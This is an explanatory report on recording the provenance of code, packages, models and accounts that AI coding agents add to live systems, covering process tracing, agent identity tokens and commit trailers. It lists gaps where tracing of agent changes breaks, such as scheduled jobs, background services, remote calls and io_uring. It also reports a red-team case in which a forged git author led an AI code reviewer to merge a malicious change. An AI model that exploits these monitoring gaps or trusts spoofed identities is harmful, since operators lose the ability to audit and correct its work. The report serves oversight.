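# Tracking the provenance of code and models that AI agents add to running systems

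## What makes a component agent-introduced

Software provenance is the record of where a part of a computer system came from, who or what chose, wrote and approved it, and how it has changed since. *PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) defines it for code as a "verifiable, auditable record of the origin, authorship, and modification history" and compares it to a chain of custody. The same idea extends to every component, meaning anything that shapes what the system does: code, packages, models, plugins, configuration, accounts and containers. The operator, the person or organisation responsible for the running system, relies on provenance to learn why a component is there and whom to ask about it.

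An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell or an editor, with some autonomy. The program that runs it, called a harness, gives the model the task, executes its tool calls and returns the results. A session is one run of the agent, from the first prompt to the end.

Agents often work under someone else's name. When a developer, Ada, starts an agent on her laptop, it can use her login, keys and permissions. The logs of the code repository and the cloud provider then show Ada, whether she wrote the code by hand or never read it. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that a commit (one saved set of changes in version control) does not name the model, harness or tools behind it, and that once the session ends there is no colleague to question. The practice is common. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*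 (2026) collected 7.8 million commits made with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, over 13 months, under the names of 185,517 distinct authors. A co-author line in the commit message identified the agent.

Code is only one of the routes by which an agent can add something to a system:

- **Written code.** An agent fixing a failed test rewrites a function and commits it.
- **Installed packages.** A script needs to handle time zones, so the agent installs a library from a public registry.
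- **Downloaded models.** Asked to add transcription, the agent fetches a speech model from a hosting site.
- **Plugins and tool servers.** The agent connects to a server that lets it query the company database.
- **Configuration.** The agent raises a timeout in the web server's settings.
- **Accounts.** The agent creates a service account so that a nightly backup can run.
- **Containers.** The agent starts a packaged copy of a database for a test and leaves it running.

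Agents can also add configuration that steers later agents. Many repositories hold context files, which give standing instructions to any agent that works there. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations (2026)* covers 148,519 commits with an AI co-author in 3,392 repositories. For each context file, it records whether one of these commits created the file and how many of them changed it.

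### Four questions inside "who made this?"

The everyday question "who made this?" runs together four others:

- Who **selected** it, deciding on this component and no other?
- Who **wrote** it?
- Who **approved** it?
- Whose **credentials** executed the change?

When a careful human developer adds a component, the same person has often chosen it, written it, approved it and installed it under their own login. With an agent, different parties do these things. Suppose Ada asks an agent for a faster sales report. The agent decides to use a caching package written by volunteers. Ada's colleague Ben approves the change, and the install command runs under Ada's login. An access log shows whose login was used, but not who chose, wrote or approved the package.

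People often confuse approval with authorship. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, described 75% of the company's new code in April 2026 as AI-generated and approved by engineers. An engineer who approves a line of code that a model wrote takes responsibility for it, but the model is still its author.

Some approvals are worth much more than others. Ada may read every line, or she may press "allow" when the harness asks to run a command and never open the file that the command writes. The record format that Kainan and Hershman propose has separate fields for the harness and model, the accountable owner and the human reviewers. The owner is mandatory and the reviewers are optional, and in their worked example the same address fills both fields. Such a record is legitimate, but a reader who sees "reviewed"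 should know that the reviewer was also the owner.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* measured how often pull requests (proposed changes awaiting acceptance) in open-source AI research repositories had a formal review from a human other than the author. Among contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%. The evidence is less clear for other contributors, because the gap in review rates between changes with and without detected AI use disappears when the analysis weights by contributor.

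### Three classes

The four answers belong in the record, but an operator sorting a whole system needs coarser categories, and three are enough. A component is **agent-introduced** if an agent wrote, selected or fetched it, whether or not a person approved it later. It is **human-configured** if a person specifically chose or wrote it. It is **unattributed** if no record is good enough to tell who or what introduced it.

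A component stays in the same class after it is approved. If approval changed the class, one click on "merge" would reclassify an agent's whole output as human work, and the operator could no longer find it.

The unattributed class exists because a missing AI mark is weak evidence that a human wrote the component. *Agent or Human? (2026)*, which studies how to detect agents' commits, labelled a commit in its training data as human if it carried no recognised sign of AI and did not come from a bot, but warns that this label "does not establish that no AI assistance was used." *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories (2026)* addressed the same doubt by taking its human samples from before each repository's first visible AI commit, and it calls even those only "more likely" human. An operator can sort old code the same way, though this helps less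 each year.

If the only classes were agent-introduced and human-introduced, any component of doubtful origin would count as human-introduced by default. For example, a forgotten service account with no ticket and no recorded creator would be treated as something a person decided to add.

### Why operators want the distinction

Incident response is the most pressing reason. When a system fails, an engineer wants to know what changed and why. If a person made the change, the engineer can call them. If an agent made it, the nearest substitute is the session's transcript, which Kainan and Hershman write "is only a pile of logs" unless something links it to the change.

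Reviewers also have reason to care whether an agent started a change, since agents' changes tend to be broader. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that about 87% of agent-started pull requests on GitHub touch several files, compared with 79% of those with no detected agent. A team may reasonably want a second reviewer for such changes.

Liability calls for slightly different information. Somebody has to answer for a component regardless of what wrote it, and Fahad and colleagues argue that every commit, human or AI, should carry a signature bound to a verified identity. Putting Ada's name on an agent's commit meets this need, but it doesn't show which of Ada's commits an agent wrote.

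Recalling agent-introduced components requires a record of which harness release produced them. If one release turns out to switch off a security check whenever a test fails, the operator needs to find everything that sessions on that release touched, across all repositories, along with any packages and accounts they added. A carmaker with a bad batch of brakes needs the batch number for the same reason. It seems right to judge a single change by its content, regardless of who wrote it, but in a recall the operator has to find the changes before anyone can judge them.

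### Hard cases

Suppose a developer asks for "a JSON parser", a routine that reads a common data format, and the agent picks a package, perhaps from dozens that would have worked. The package is agent-introduced because the agent chose it. If the developer had named the package, it would be human-configured, even if the agent typed the install command. If the developer named the package but left the version open, the agent still chose the version, which matters when only some versions have a flaw.

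Suppose an agent writes a forty-line function and a person rewrites twenty of the lines. If version control kept the two edits separate, each line can be traced to its author. But a fault may lie in how the old and new lines work together, and the person may have changed the wording of the agent's code while keeping its design. The cautious approach is to treat the whole function as agent-introduced while any of the agent's lines survive, and to list the person as a second author, though a recall will then sometimes check a function that was fine. The choice of unit also matters in research. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* used comments that hint at AI to identify 42,792 functions and similar pieces, and separately 9,843 whole files.

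When a package pulls in other packages, its maintainers chose those indirect dependencies, and nobody at the operator did. The most workable rule is that indirect dependencies inherit the status of the parent package. If an agent picked the parent, they are agent-introduced. If a person picked it, they count as human-configured, with a note that the choice was indirect. The note is important because the person has probably never heard of these packages, so "specifically chosen" describes them only loosely. If an agent later updates the versions of indirect dependencies, it has made its own selection, and the updated packages should count as agent-introduced.

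It is harder to tell whether a component is agent-introduced when it arrives long after the agent's session has ended. For example, an agent writes a script in March, and in August a scheduled job runs the script and downloads a model. The August log shows only the job's service account. If the script names one exact model file, the agent selected that file and the model is agent-introduced, despite the delay. If the script asks for "the latest version", the agent chose the source, but the publisher's release schedule determined which file arrived. In that case, the person who approved the script in March could not have approved the model, which may not have existed yet. A useful record links the model to the script and the script to the session.

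The last case is code that a person copies from a chat window and pastes into a file. A chat model that only returns text is not an agent in the sense used here, because it does not act on the system. A person chose the code and added it, so the component is human-configured, with a model as its author. Usually nothing records that authorship. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution (2026)* examined the repositories of three cohorts of students on a prototyping course and found no commits with an agent's co-author line. Where AI help was recorded at all, the students had mentioned it in prose. Some developers credit the AI tool in a comment beside the code. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories (2026)* searched GitHub for such comments and recovered 35,278 blocks of code from them. The comments are voluntary, so we can't tell from them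 how many people pasted code without leaving one.

### How much code AI writes

Published figures run from 10% to more than 80%, and much of the spread comes from what each one counts.

The highest reported shares of AI-written code come from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's production code can be attributed to its model, Claude. The company's leaders have given an estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. A footnote says that the attribution process has gaps and that the remaining lines include auto-generated material, so subtracting from 100 does not give the human-written share. In 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* questioned an earlier 90% claim about the company. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code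 is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Google's share rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in the autumn of 2025 and then to 75%.

*More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that more than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, and that they numbered 110 million. Rojas adds that this share is a minimum, because it covers only agents GitHub can detect, and that it measures pull requests rather than lines of code. A person may have rewritten much of a draft before anyone merged it.

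Third-party counts of public code are lower. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) found agents' marks on 32.5% of the public pull requests it sampled, in data up to 27 September. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found agents as co-authors on 10% of pull requests across a million critical open-source repositories in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October. GitHub's own share rose quickly over the summer, so some of the difference between those two counts is probably due to their different dates.

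Surveys can cover code from chat windows and editor suggestions, which leave no mark, but they rely on people's estimates. The code-analysis company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their 2025 code on average. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which reports the survey, notes that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured. The most reliable broad figure available is at least two in five new pull requests on GitHub, but it covers only proposed code changes and leaves out the models, accounts and containers that agents add to live systems.

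### Digest, signature, attestation and SBOM

Most methods for keeping better records rely on four techniques. A small file called greeting.txt, which contains the five letters "hello", can illustrate all four.

A **digest** is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. With SHA-256, a standard method, the digest of greeting.txt, which contains only the word "hello", begins 2cf24dba. If the h is capitalized, the digest begins 185f8db3. Anyone who noted the original digest can tell from the new one that the file has changed, but not who changed it.

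A **signature** ties the file to a key. Ada's computer creates it by combining the digest with a secret key that only she should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A successful check shows that somebody with access to Ada's key signed exactly these bytes. If her agent can use the key, its signatures look the same as hers.

An **attestation** is a signed, machine-readable statement about an artifact. An attestation for greeting.txt might record that the file with digest 2cf24dba… came out of session a1b2, on a particular model, with Ada as owner. According to Kainan and Hershman, a valid signature shows that a known signer issued the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement may still be false or leave out something important. A later section compares attestation formats.

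An **SBOM**, or software bill of materials, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The SBOM for Ada's program might list greeting.txt and a package called text-tools, version 2.1. When someone finds a flaw in text-tools 2.1, her employer can search its SBOMs for every product that contains that version. Kainan and Hershman note that this search cannot show which session added the package, which model and tools that session used, or whether a person reviewed the change.

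## Recording which agent or person made a change on a live system

Operators can show later which session added text-tools 2.1 only if something on the live system records the change when it happens. They can draw on the identity under which the change ran and on its process lineage, the chain of parent processes that led to it. Each source covers changes that the other misses.

### What the operating system records

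A process is a running program. Linux gives each process a number, stores the number of the process that started it, and runs it under a user ID, which determines what the process may read and change. When a process creates a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) sets the file's owner to that user ID. Monitoring software can usually identify the container a process runs in, because the kernel keeps each container's processes in a separate group.

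The file's metadata records its owner but not the program that wrote it. After that program's process ends, the kernel can reuse its process ID. Unless a tool logged the launch, an engineer who finds the file months later can learn little beyond whose account created it. Linux's audit log, if an administrator has turned it on, also records a login ID, which stays the same when a user switches to the administrator account. If Ada installs something as administrator, the log still shows her login ID.

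This works badly for agents because a new process inherits almost everything from its parent. If Ada starts an agent from her shell (the program that runs the commands she types), the agent gets her user ID, her login ID and any access tokens in the shell's settings. Every command the agent runs inherits them too, so the logs show Ada's name for the agent's work. Only the process names and numbers differ, and many logs don't keep those.

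*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), criticises this arrangement. It warns that an agent with access to a local user account can impersonate the user, and that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove later that a particular person did something. If a table is deleted from Ada's account, for example, neither she nor the operator can prove whether she did it.

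### Separate identities for agents

NIST proposes treating agents as "first-class entities with their own unique identifiers", giving each one its own credentials and permissions, and binding it to the person or system that runs it.

On a single machine, the simplest step is for an administrator to create a separate system user, such as ada-agent, and start the agent's harness under it. The agent's files then belong to ada-agent, and one search command lists them all. But if the agent is allowed to install packages as administrator, the administrator account owns those files, and copying a file can change its owner. All of the agent's sessions also share the account, so ownership doesn't show which session wrote a file. The account doesn't identify the agent to a cloud provider either, because the provider uses the token in the request.

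For programs that talk to other services, many operators use SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, describe it as a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to workloads, meaning programs as they run in production. SPIRE is software that implements it. An agent gets its identity in four steps:

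1. The operator registers a name, such as spiffe://example.com/reporting-agent, and the conditions a process must meet to use it, such as running under a certain account in a certain part of the cluster.
2. When the agent's process starts, it asks a SPIRE program on the same machine for an identity.
3. SPIRE checks the process against the conditions. It gets the facts from the operating system and the cluster software, so the process can't simply claim to be the reporting agent.
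4. If the conditions hold, SPIRE issues a certificate with that name, which expires soon and which SPIRE renews while the process runs.

The agent presents the certificate to other services, so it doesn't need a stored password that someone could copy. Red Hat's engineers use SPIRE this way in Rossoctl, their software for managing agents on clusters, which restricts the network traffic of any workload that can't prove its identity. But Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) lists SPIRE's audit trail as "None", so the services that accept the certificates have to log them, or the identity leaves no record of what the agent did. SPIRE also doesn't show where the workload's code came from, although an experimental feature can refuse an identity to any workload that runs an unsigned container image.

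A workload identity tends to be too coarse for a recall. If one container handles forty sessions a day, all forty share the same name unless the operator registers each session separately. A short-lived token issued for one session is more precise, because every log entry with that token belongs to that session.

NIST recommends short-lived tokens for security reasons too. Static keys don't prove who is using them, and people often leave them in configuration files and logs. Anyone who obtains a copy of an ordinary bearer token can use it. Some newer schemes also make the sender prove that it holds a matching secret key, so a copied token is useless without that key. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse on 15 September.

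### Tokens that name both the person and the agent

If the agent has its own token, the log shows the agent but may not show whom it was working for. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes tokens that can identify both. It extends OAuth, the most common standard for granting programs access to online services, and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If an agent impersonates a user named Ada, its token identifies only her, and the service that receives it can't tell the agent from Ada. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it is acting for Ada.

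To get a delegated token, the harness sends two existing tokens to the authorization server, the service that issues tokens. The subject token represents Ada, and the actor token represents the agent. The server validates both and can also check whether Ada's token contains a "may_act" field that permits this agent to act for her. It then issues a new token for one service. Without the actor token, delegation is impossible and the new token identifies only Ada. Even when the harness sends both, the server's policy determines whether the new token identifies both Ada and the agent.

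A delegated token for session a1b2 might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | https://login.example.com | The server that issued the token |
| aud | https://packages.example.com | The service that should accept it |
| nbf | 1796115600 | Not valid before 09:00 UTC on 1 December 2026 |
| exp | 1796116200 | Expires ten minutes later |
| scope | packages:publish | What the holder may do |
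| sub | ada@example.com | The person on whose behalf the agent acts |
| act: sub | spiffe://example.com/session-a1b2 | The agent that is acting |

The last two rows separate Ada from the agent. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the server can issue a token that lists the second agent as the current actor and the first in a nested "act" field. Jones and colleagues allow services to base access decisions only on the current actor, with earlier actors included for information.

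The exchange helps only if the package service logs the "act" field. If the service logs only "sub", as older software may, its records show only Ada. The exchange also leaves Ada's original token valid, so if the harness still holds it, the agent can use it directly and appear in the logs as Ada. An operator who wants reliable records therefore has to keep people's own tokens out of the agent's reach.

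The "sub" field doesn't show that Ada agreed to this particular upload. She may have approved it in the harness, but NIST notes that when agents ask too often, people learn to click "allow" by reflex, and argues that such approvals weaken the accountability they were meant to provide.

The standard also has no agreed way to mark an actor as an AI agent. In Jones and colleagues' example, the actor is admin@example.com, which could be a person or a program. McGuinness (2026) observes that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent delegation or classify types of actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness's individual proposal to the internet standards body IETF, would add a machine-readable field for the actor's type. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found no interoperable rules for preserving and validating the delegation path when several services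 exchange tokens in turn, and they propose six alternative formats in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. Until the IETF settles on an approach, an operator with several suppliers should expect each to record delegation a little differently.

*AI Identity* (2026) observes that provenance can establish where an agent came from and how it was built, but can't prove why it acts as it does. Better tokens won't remove this limit, because the token still correctly names Ada and session a1b2 even if an outsider's text has misled the agent.

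### Where NIST's work stands

NIST plans a practice guide on agent identity but has not yet published it. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues came out in February 2026 and was open for comment until 2 April. Its aims include distinguishing agents from people in access systems, linking agents to specific users, and tying each logged action to the agent that took it. Basic questions remain open in the paper, such as what metadata an agent's identity needs and whether that identity should last for one task or longer. The project would start with agents inside organisations and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

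The August post drew on the public comments. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on 27 October. The listing for a 10 November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), reports over 600 formal responses to the concept paper and still describes the demonstration project as "planned".

Other groups have moved faster. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) reached version 1.0 on 20 March. The white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* concludes that today's frameworks handle simple cases, but lists delegated authority and telling AI workloads apart among the long-term questions.

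### Following the processes an agent starts

Process lineage (which process started which) can help identify an agent's changes even when the agent uses a person's account, because the agent's commands still descend from the harness process. The record has to come from the kernel, since the harness logs only its own tool calls. If a tool call runs a script that starts three more programs, the harness's log may show only one line.

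Modern tools collect these events with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process launch or a file write. Before loading such a program, the kernel checks that it will finish and won't access memory it shouldn't. The security monitors Falco and Tetragon work this way. They watch for suspicious activity of all kinds, so an operator who wants to follow agents has to add a rule that selects the harness and its descendant processes.

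AgentSight, a research system, has such a rule built in. As Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe it, a filter in the kernel tracks each new process, builds a family tree with the agent at the root, and passes on events only from that tree. Agent-Warden, a newer research system, also labels files. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, define four rules for spreading a mark from the agent:

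- A new process gets its parent's mark, and keeps it if it switches to running a different program.
- A file gets the mark when a marked process writes to it.
- A process gets the mark when it reads a marked file.
- A parent process gets the mark when a marked child ends.

The first two rules are enough to trace a package install. Suppose Ada's agent decides to install text-tools 2.1 and then run a test. All the processes below have Ada's user ID.

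| Event | Process | Parent | Effect of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's shell starts the harness | 4100 | 4012 | The operator's rule marks the harness as session a1b2 |
| The harness starts a shell for a tool call | 4127 | 4100 | The new shell inherits the mark |
| That shell starts pip, Python's package manager, to install text-tools 2.1 | 4128 | 4127 | pip inherits the mark |
| pip writes the file text_tools/core.py | 4128 | 4127 | The file gets the mark |

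An engineer who later finds core.py can look up the write, see that process 4128 made it, and trace that process's parents up to the harness. The log needs start times as well as process numbers, since the kernel reuses the numbers. Some software also records its own parent processes, as the beacon described in the section on packages did.

The trace shows that the agent ran the install, but not who selected the package. If Ada had told the agent to install text-tools 2.1, the package would be human-configured, but the four events would look the same. AgentSight can help because it also captures the harness's conversation with the model. It reads the text where the harness's encryption library handles it unencrypted, then links the model's replies to system events by using the family tree, looking for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and matching file names and commands.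 An operator can then compare the prompt with the install to see whether Ada named the package. The drawback is that the log contains everything in the prompts, including any passwords that people paste into them.

### Overhead and coverage

In published tests, AgentSight slowed an agent by a few percent. Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on three tasks, each three times with AgentSight and three times without it. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time needed to examine a repository, 4.9% to writing code and 0.4% to compiling. The average of 2.9% is consistent with the paper's claim that the overhead is under 3%, but the largest slowdown was in writing code, the most typical agent task. These numbers are rough because there were so few runs and models take different amounts of time on each attempt.

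Cui and colleagues measured Agent-Warden's effect on running time over 90 rounds of a synthetic workload that launched processes and then read, wrote and renamed files 1,000 times. Agent-Warden added between 0.2% and 3.5%, depending on the machine and on how the system stored its marks. The lowest result, on a desktop-class processor, had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, so it is hard to distinguish from zero. They didn't measure Falco or Tetragon because, they argued, those tools record different events and a comparison would be misleading.

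There is less evidence on how much these systems catch. In one test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program then read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs for each of its two storage methods on each of two machines. Langfuse, a tool that logs what an agent application reports about itself, could not trace the chain once the unrelated program took over. Because the scenario was fixed in advance, this result shows only that the rules work as designed. Neither team measured what share of an agent's changes its system would catch during ordinary work.

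### Where the chain breaks

Scheduled jobs are the simplest way to lose the link between an agent and its changes. Suppose the agent sets up a script to run every night. The system's scheduler starts it, so its parent is the scheduler and it has no link to the harness. A rule that follows only parent and child processes leaves the job unmarked. Agent-Warden can restore the link because it marks the script when the agent writes it, then marks the shell that reads the script. Cui and colleagues saw this kind of link survive for tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended. But Agent-Warden keeps its marks in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts, and sometimes sooner if memory runs short. A script written in March is unlikely to still have its mark in August. Storing the marks on disk would fix this but make the system somewhat slower. Agent-Warden also misses file access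 through two less common routes, memory-mapped files and an interface called io_uring.

Background services are also hard to trace to the agent that started them. When an agent asks the system's service manager to start a database, the service manager becomes the parent. If the agent instead starts a process through an intermediate program that then exits, Linux gives the process a new parent, often the service manager again. Running each agent in its own container reduces the problem, because a process normally stays in the container's group even after it changes parents. NIST also suggests containers for local agents, as a safety measure. However, an agent that can ask the host to start new containers can still create processes outside its own container.

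The local trace ends when the agent makes a remote call. If the agent asks a cloud provider to create a service account, the laptop's kernel records only a network connection, because the account is created on machines the kernel doesn't monitor. To trace the change, the operator depends on the delegated token, which helps only if the cloud provider logs its "act" field. Putting the same session ID in the token and the local process log lets an engineer match the two records without guessing from the times.

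Lineage can also lead to a person's work being attributed to the agent. Many code editors contain both an agent and a terminal for the user. If the operator's rule marks the whole editor, a package that the user installs from that terminal looks like the agent's. A better rule marks only the process that executes the agent's tool calls. When the harness lets people type commands into the agent's session, only the harness can distinguish their commands from the agent's, so it has to log which ones were typed.

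The two remaining Agent-Warden rules create a broader version of this error. If Ada opens a file that the agent wrote, her editor gets the mark, and so does every file she saves from then on. The rule about ending processes, applied as written, would also mark the shell she launched the harness from and whatever she runs there afterwards. Cui and colleagues accept some false links to avoid losing more real ones, which makes sense for a security investigation. To sort components, an operator should treat only the launches and writes as evidence that an agent introduced something, and use the other links as leads.

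If several agents share one registry credential, as in the OpenAI incident covered in a later section, the registry's log shows the same name for all of them. An engineer can try to match each upload to a process log by time, but only if every machine kept such a log and the clocks agree. Even then, it may be impossible to distinguish two agents that upload within the same second.

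## Marking agent-written code in version control

A process log can show that session a1b2 wrote a file on Ada's laptop. Before the code runs in production, it is usually committed to git, the most widely used version control system, but the commit doesn't include the laptop's log. An engineer who later asks where the code came from has to rely on the commit or a record linked to it.

### What a commit records

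A git commit points to a snapshot of the project's files and to the commit or commits before it. It also contains an author, a committer, two dates, a message and sometimes a signature. Git hashes all of this to get the commit's ID. The CyberSec Guru's *GitHub’s “Verified” Commit Isn’t Unique* notes that the hash covers even the bytes of the signature. Changing any part therefore produces a different commit with a different ID.

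A commit's author is the person who created the change, and its committer is the person who applied it to the repository. Clawdemy's *Lesson* says that these are usually the same person, but that they differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a contributor's patch. The author's name stays with the change when someone moves it to another branch.

Git takes the author and committer names from settings on the user's machine and doesn't check them. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* examines a commit that appears to come from the chief executive of the software company Vercel, and labels its author name, email address and date "Trivially Spoofable". The commit's digest is valid, but it only shows that the contents match the commit ID, and a commit with a forged author name would also have a valid digest.

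A signature is better evidence, though it doesn't show whether Ada or an agent using her key made it. Git also doesn't require the key to belong to the named author, so a hosting site or the operator has to check that the two match.

In April 2026, researchers at the security company Manifold Security put a well-known developer's name in the author field of a malicious change and submitted it to an automated reviewer that ran on Anthropic's Claude. According to *co authored by is a lie*, the reviewer took the forged author for a "recognised industry legend", approved the change and merged it. SC Media attributes the failure to trust in git's identity fields rather than a flaw in git.

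If a review policy depends on who made a change, the identity should come from something the operator can verify, such as the account that uploaded the change or a key registered to one person. The code should still be checked even when the identity is verified, since an agent may have made the change under a trusted colleague's login.

### Trailers, bot accounts and agent signatures

The most common mark for agent-written code is a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message with a label and a value. Usually the label is "Co-authored-by" and the value is the name of an AI product. A harness can add the trailer automatically, and it is easy to search for. But it is as easy to forge as the author field, and easier to lose, since anyone who edits the message can delete it.

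Some agents commit under their own accounts. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), Copilot's cloud agent appears as the author of its commits, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code's commits typically list the person as author and Claude as co-author, so an operator who searches only for AI co-authors will miss all commits by Copilot's cloud agent.

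Since March, the cloud agent has also added an "Agent-Logs-Url" trailer, which links the commit to the session logs. This is more useful than a name, because a reviewer can use the logs to find out why the agent made the change. GitHub calls the link permanent, but the logs are outside the repository, so a copy of the repository contains only the link.

An operator can also give the agent its own signing key. Of the three marks, only a signature resists forgery, provided that people can't use the agent's key and the agent can't use theirs. However, a signature applies only to one exact commit. If someone later moves or combines the agent's commits, git creates new ones without the agent's signatures. A signature also can't show which session produced the change unless the signed message includes that information. The next section describes signed session evidence, which provides it.

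Sometimes the only disclosure of an agent's work is outside git. In *The Attribution Problem*, kody-w (2026) describes how Claude Code wrote 338 lines of code, copied a project, uploaded a branch and opened a pull request. The project merged the change on 25 January 2026, and kody-w learned of it weeks later. The pull request's description includes the words "Generated with Claude Code", but the git author is kody-w, so an engineer with only a copy of the repository would see a person's name and no sign of an agent.

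### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

The Linux kernel project required a mark on agent-written code for part of 2026, then abandoned the requirement. Its experience is the best available evidence of how much agent-written code gets marked when marking depends on contributors.

Early in the year, the kernel project added the rule to its documentation, requiring a trailer with the name of the AI tool and the model version, such as "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus". On 1 July, Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, proposed replacing these details with the single word "LLM", arguing that they gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. The project adopted the shorter form. Operators lost a way to find the changes that a faulty model helped to write, because "Assisted-by: LLM" doesn't identify the model.

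The next day, another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed deleting the rule. In the patch, which Pinchart (2026) quoted in a reply on the kernel's mailing list, Layton argued that contributors followed the rule unevenly and that its purpose was unclear. Hildenbrand (2026) wrote that, as a maintainer, he couldn't tell whether a contributor had used a language model if the tag was missing, and that the tag didn't show him how a model had been used. In another message in the thread, a developer asked how much help from a model should require a tag, and contrasted a patch generated from a single prompt with one that the contributor had carefully reviewed.

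Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports a count by LWN, a news site for Linux developers. Of the 18,533 non-merge commits in the 7.3 development cycle up to its seventh release candidate, 1,884, or about 10%, had the tag marking AI assistance. One maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. The two figures don't give a rate of compliance, because Airlie was estimating the share of contributors, not commits. But if AI had helped with only half of the commits, about one in five of those would have been tagged.

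The figure was low for several reasons. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that many contributors didn't know about the requirement and others deliberately left the tag out. According to Linux Stans, some feared a backlash against people who use AI coding tools, and few maintainers asked. At a summit in Prague on 8 October, the maintainers agreed to drop the tag, and the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidance no longer mentions it.

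The guidance still forbids agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line. A person who adds this line certifies that they have the right to submit the code, and the project holds them responsible for reviewing it. The kernel's history therefore still shows who is responsible for a change, but it no longer has a standard place to record whether a model wrote the code.

Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes LWN's account of the summit, where the suggestion was to put this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Konstantin Ryabitsev had suggested the same thing in an earlier debate that LWN covered. A cover letter helps the reviewer because it has room to explain how the contributor used the tool. It is much less useful to someone investigating a fault two years later, because the email isn't part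 of the commit. LPAR objects that nobody will then be able to tell easily whether generated code introduced a defect.

The Linux kernel is unusually open to AI tools. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted generated contributions because of concerns about quality, copyright and licensing. A ban probably makes the marks even less complete, since contributors who ignore it have a strong reason to hide their use of AI.

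### When the editor marks the wrong code

Automatic marks don't rely on people to remember or disclose them, but the software can make mistakes. In March 2026, Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, had a setting that could add a line naming Copilot as a co-author. The setting was off by default, and users could turn it on for code from the chat feature or for any generated code, including automatic completions.

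On 16 April, Microsoft changed the default to the broadest value. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that VS Code then credited Copilot even when Copilot had not helped and the user had disabled AI features. In *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, the user adithyassekhar complained that the co-author line appeared on code written entirely by hand. TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* reports that Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119.

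A commenter replying to adithyassekhar's post described a different problem. Their commit had received a Copilot co-author line after automatic completion changed one variable name. The line was accurate under the setting's definition, since the commit contained some generated text, but a reader who sees "co-authored" would assume Copilot had written much more than that.

False marks are awkward to remove. *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, a ticket on the code site of the telecommunications standards body 3GPP, is a request to remove a mistaken Copilot line from one commit. A commit's ID is a digest that covers its message, so correcting the message creates a new commit with a new ID. Every later commit on the branch must change too, because each includes the ID of the one before it. Colleagues with copies of the old history then have to switch to the new one. Many teams will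 reasonably decide to leave the false line in place.

An operator whose developers used the affected versions should treat a Copilot trailer from that period as a lead to check. The code is agent-introduced if session logs confirm the trailer, but "unattributed" is the safer class if no other evidence supports it.

### Recording individual lines with Agent Trace

A trailer applies to a whole commit, which may mix an agent's work with a person's. To separate them, software has to record each edit as it happens, because git stores only the finished snapshots. Harnesses and editors can do this with hooks, which are small programs that run automatically after a chosen event:

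1. The agent asks the harness to change a file.
2. The harness makes the change and runs the hook, passing it the file's path, the new text and the session's ID.
3. The hook finds the new text in the file and works out its line numbers.
4. The hook saves a record of those lines, along with the model and the session.

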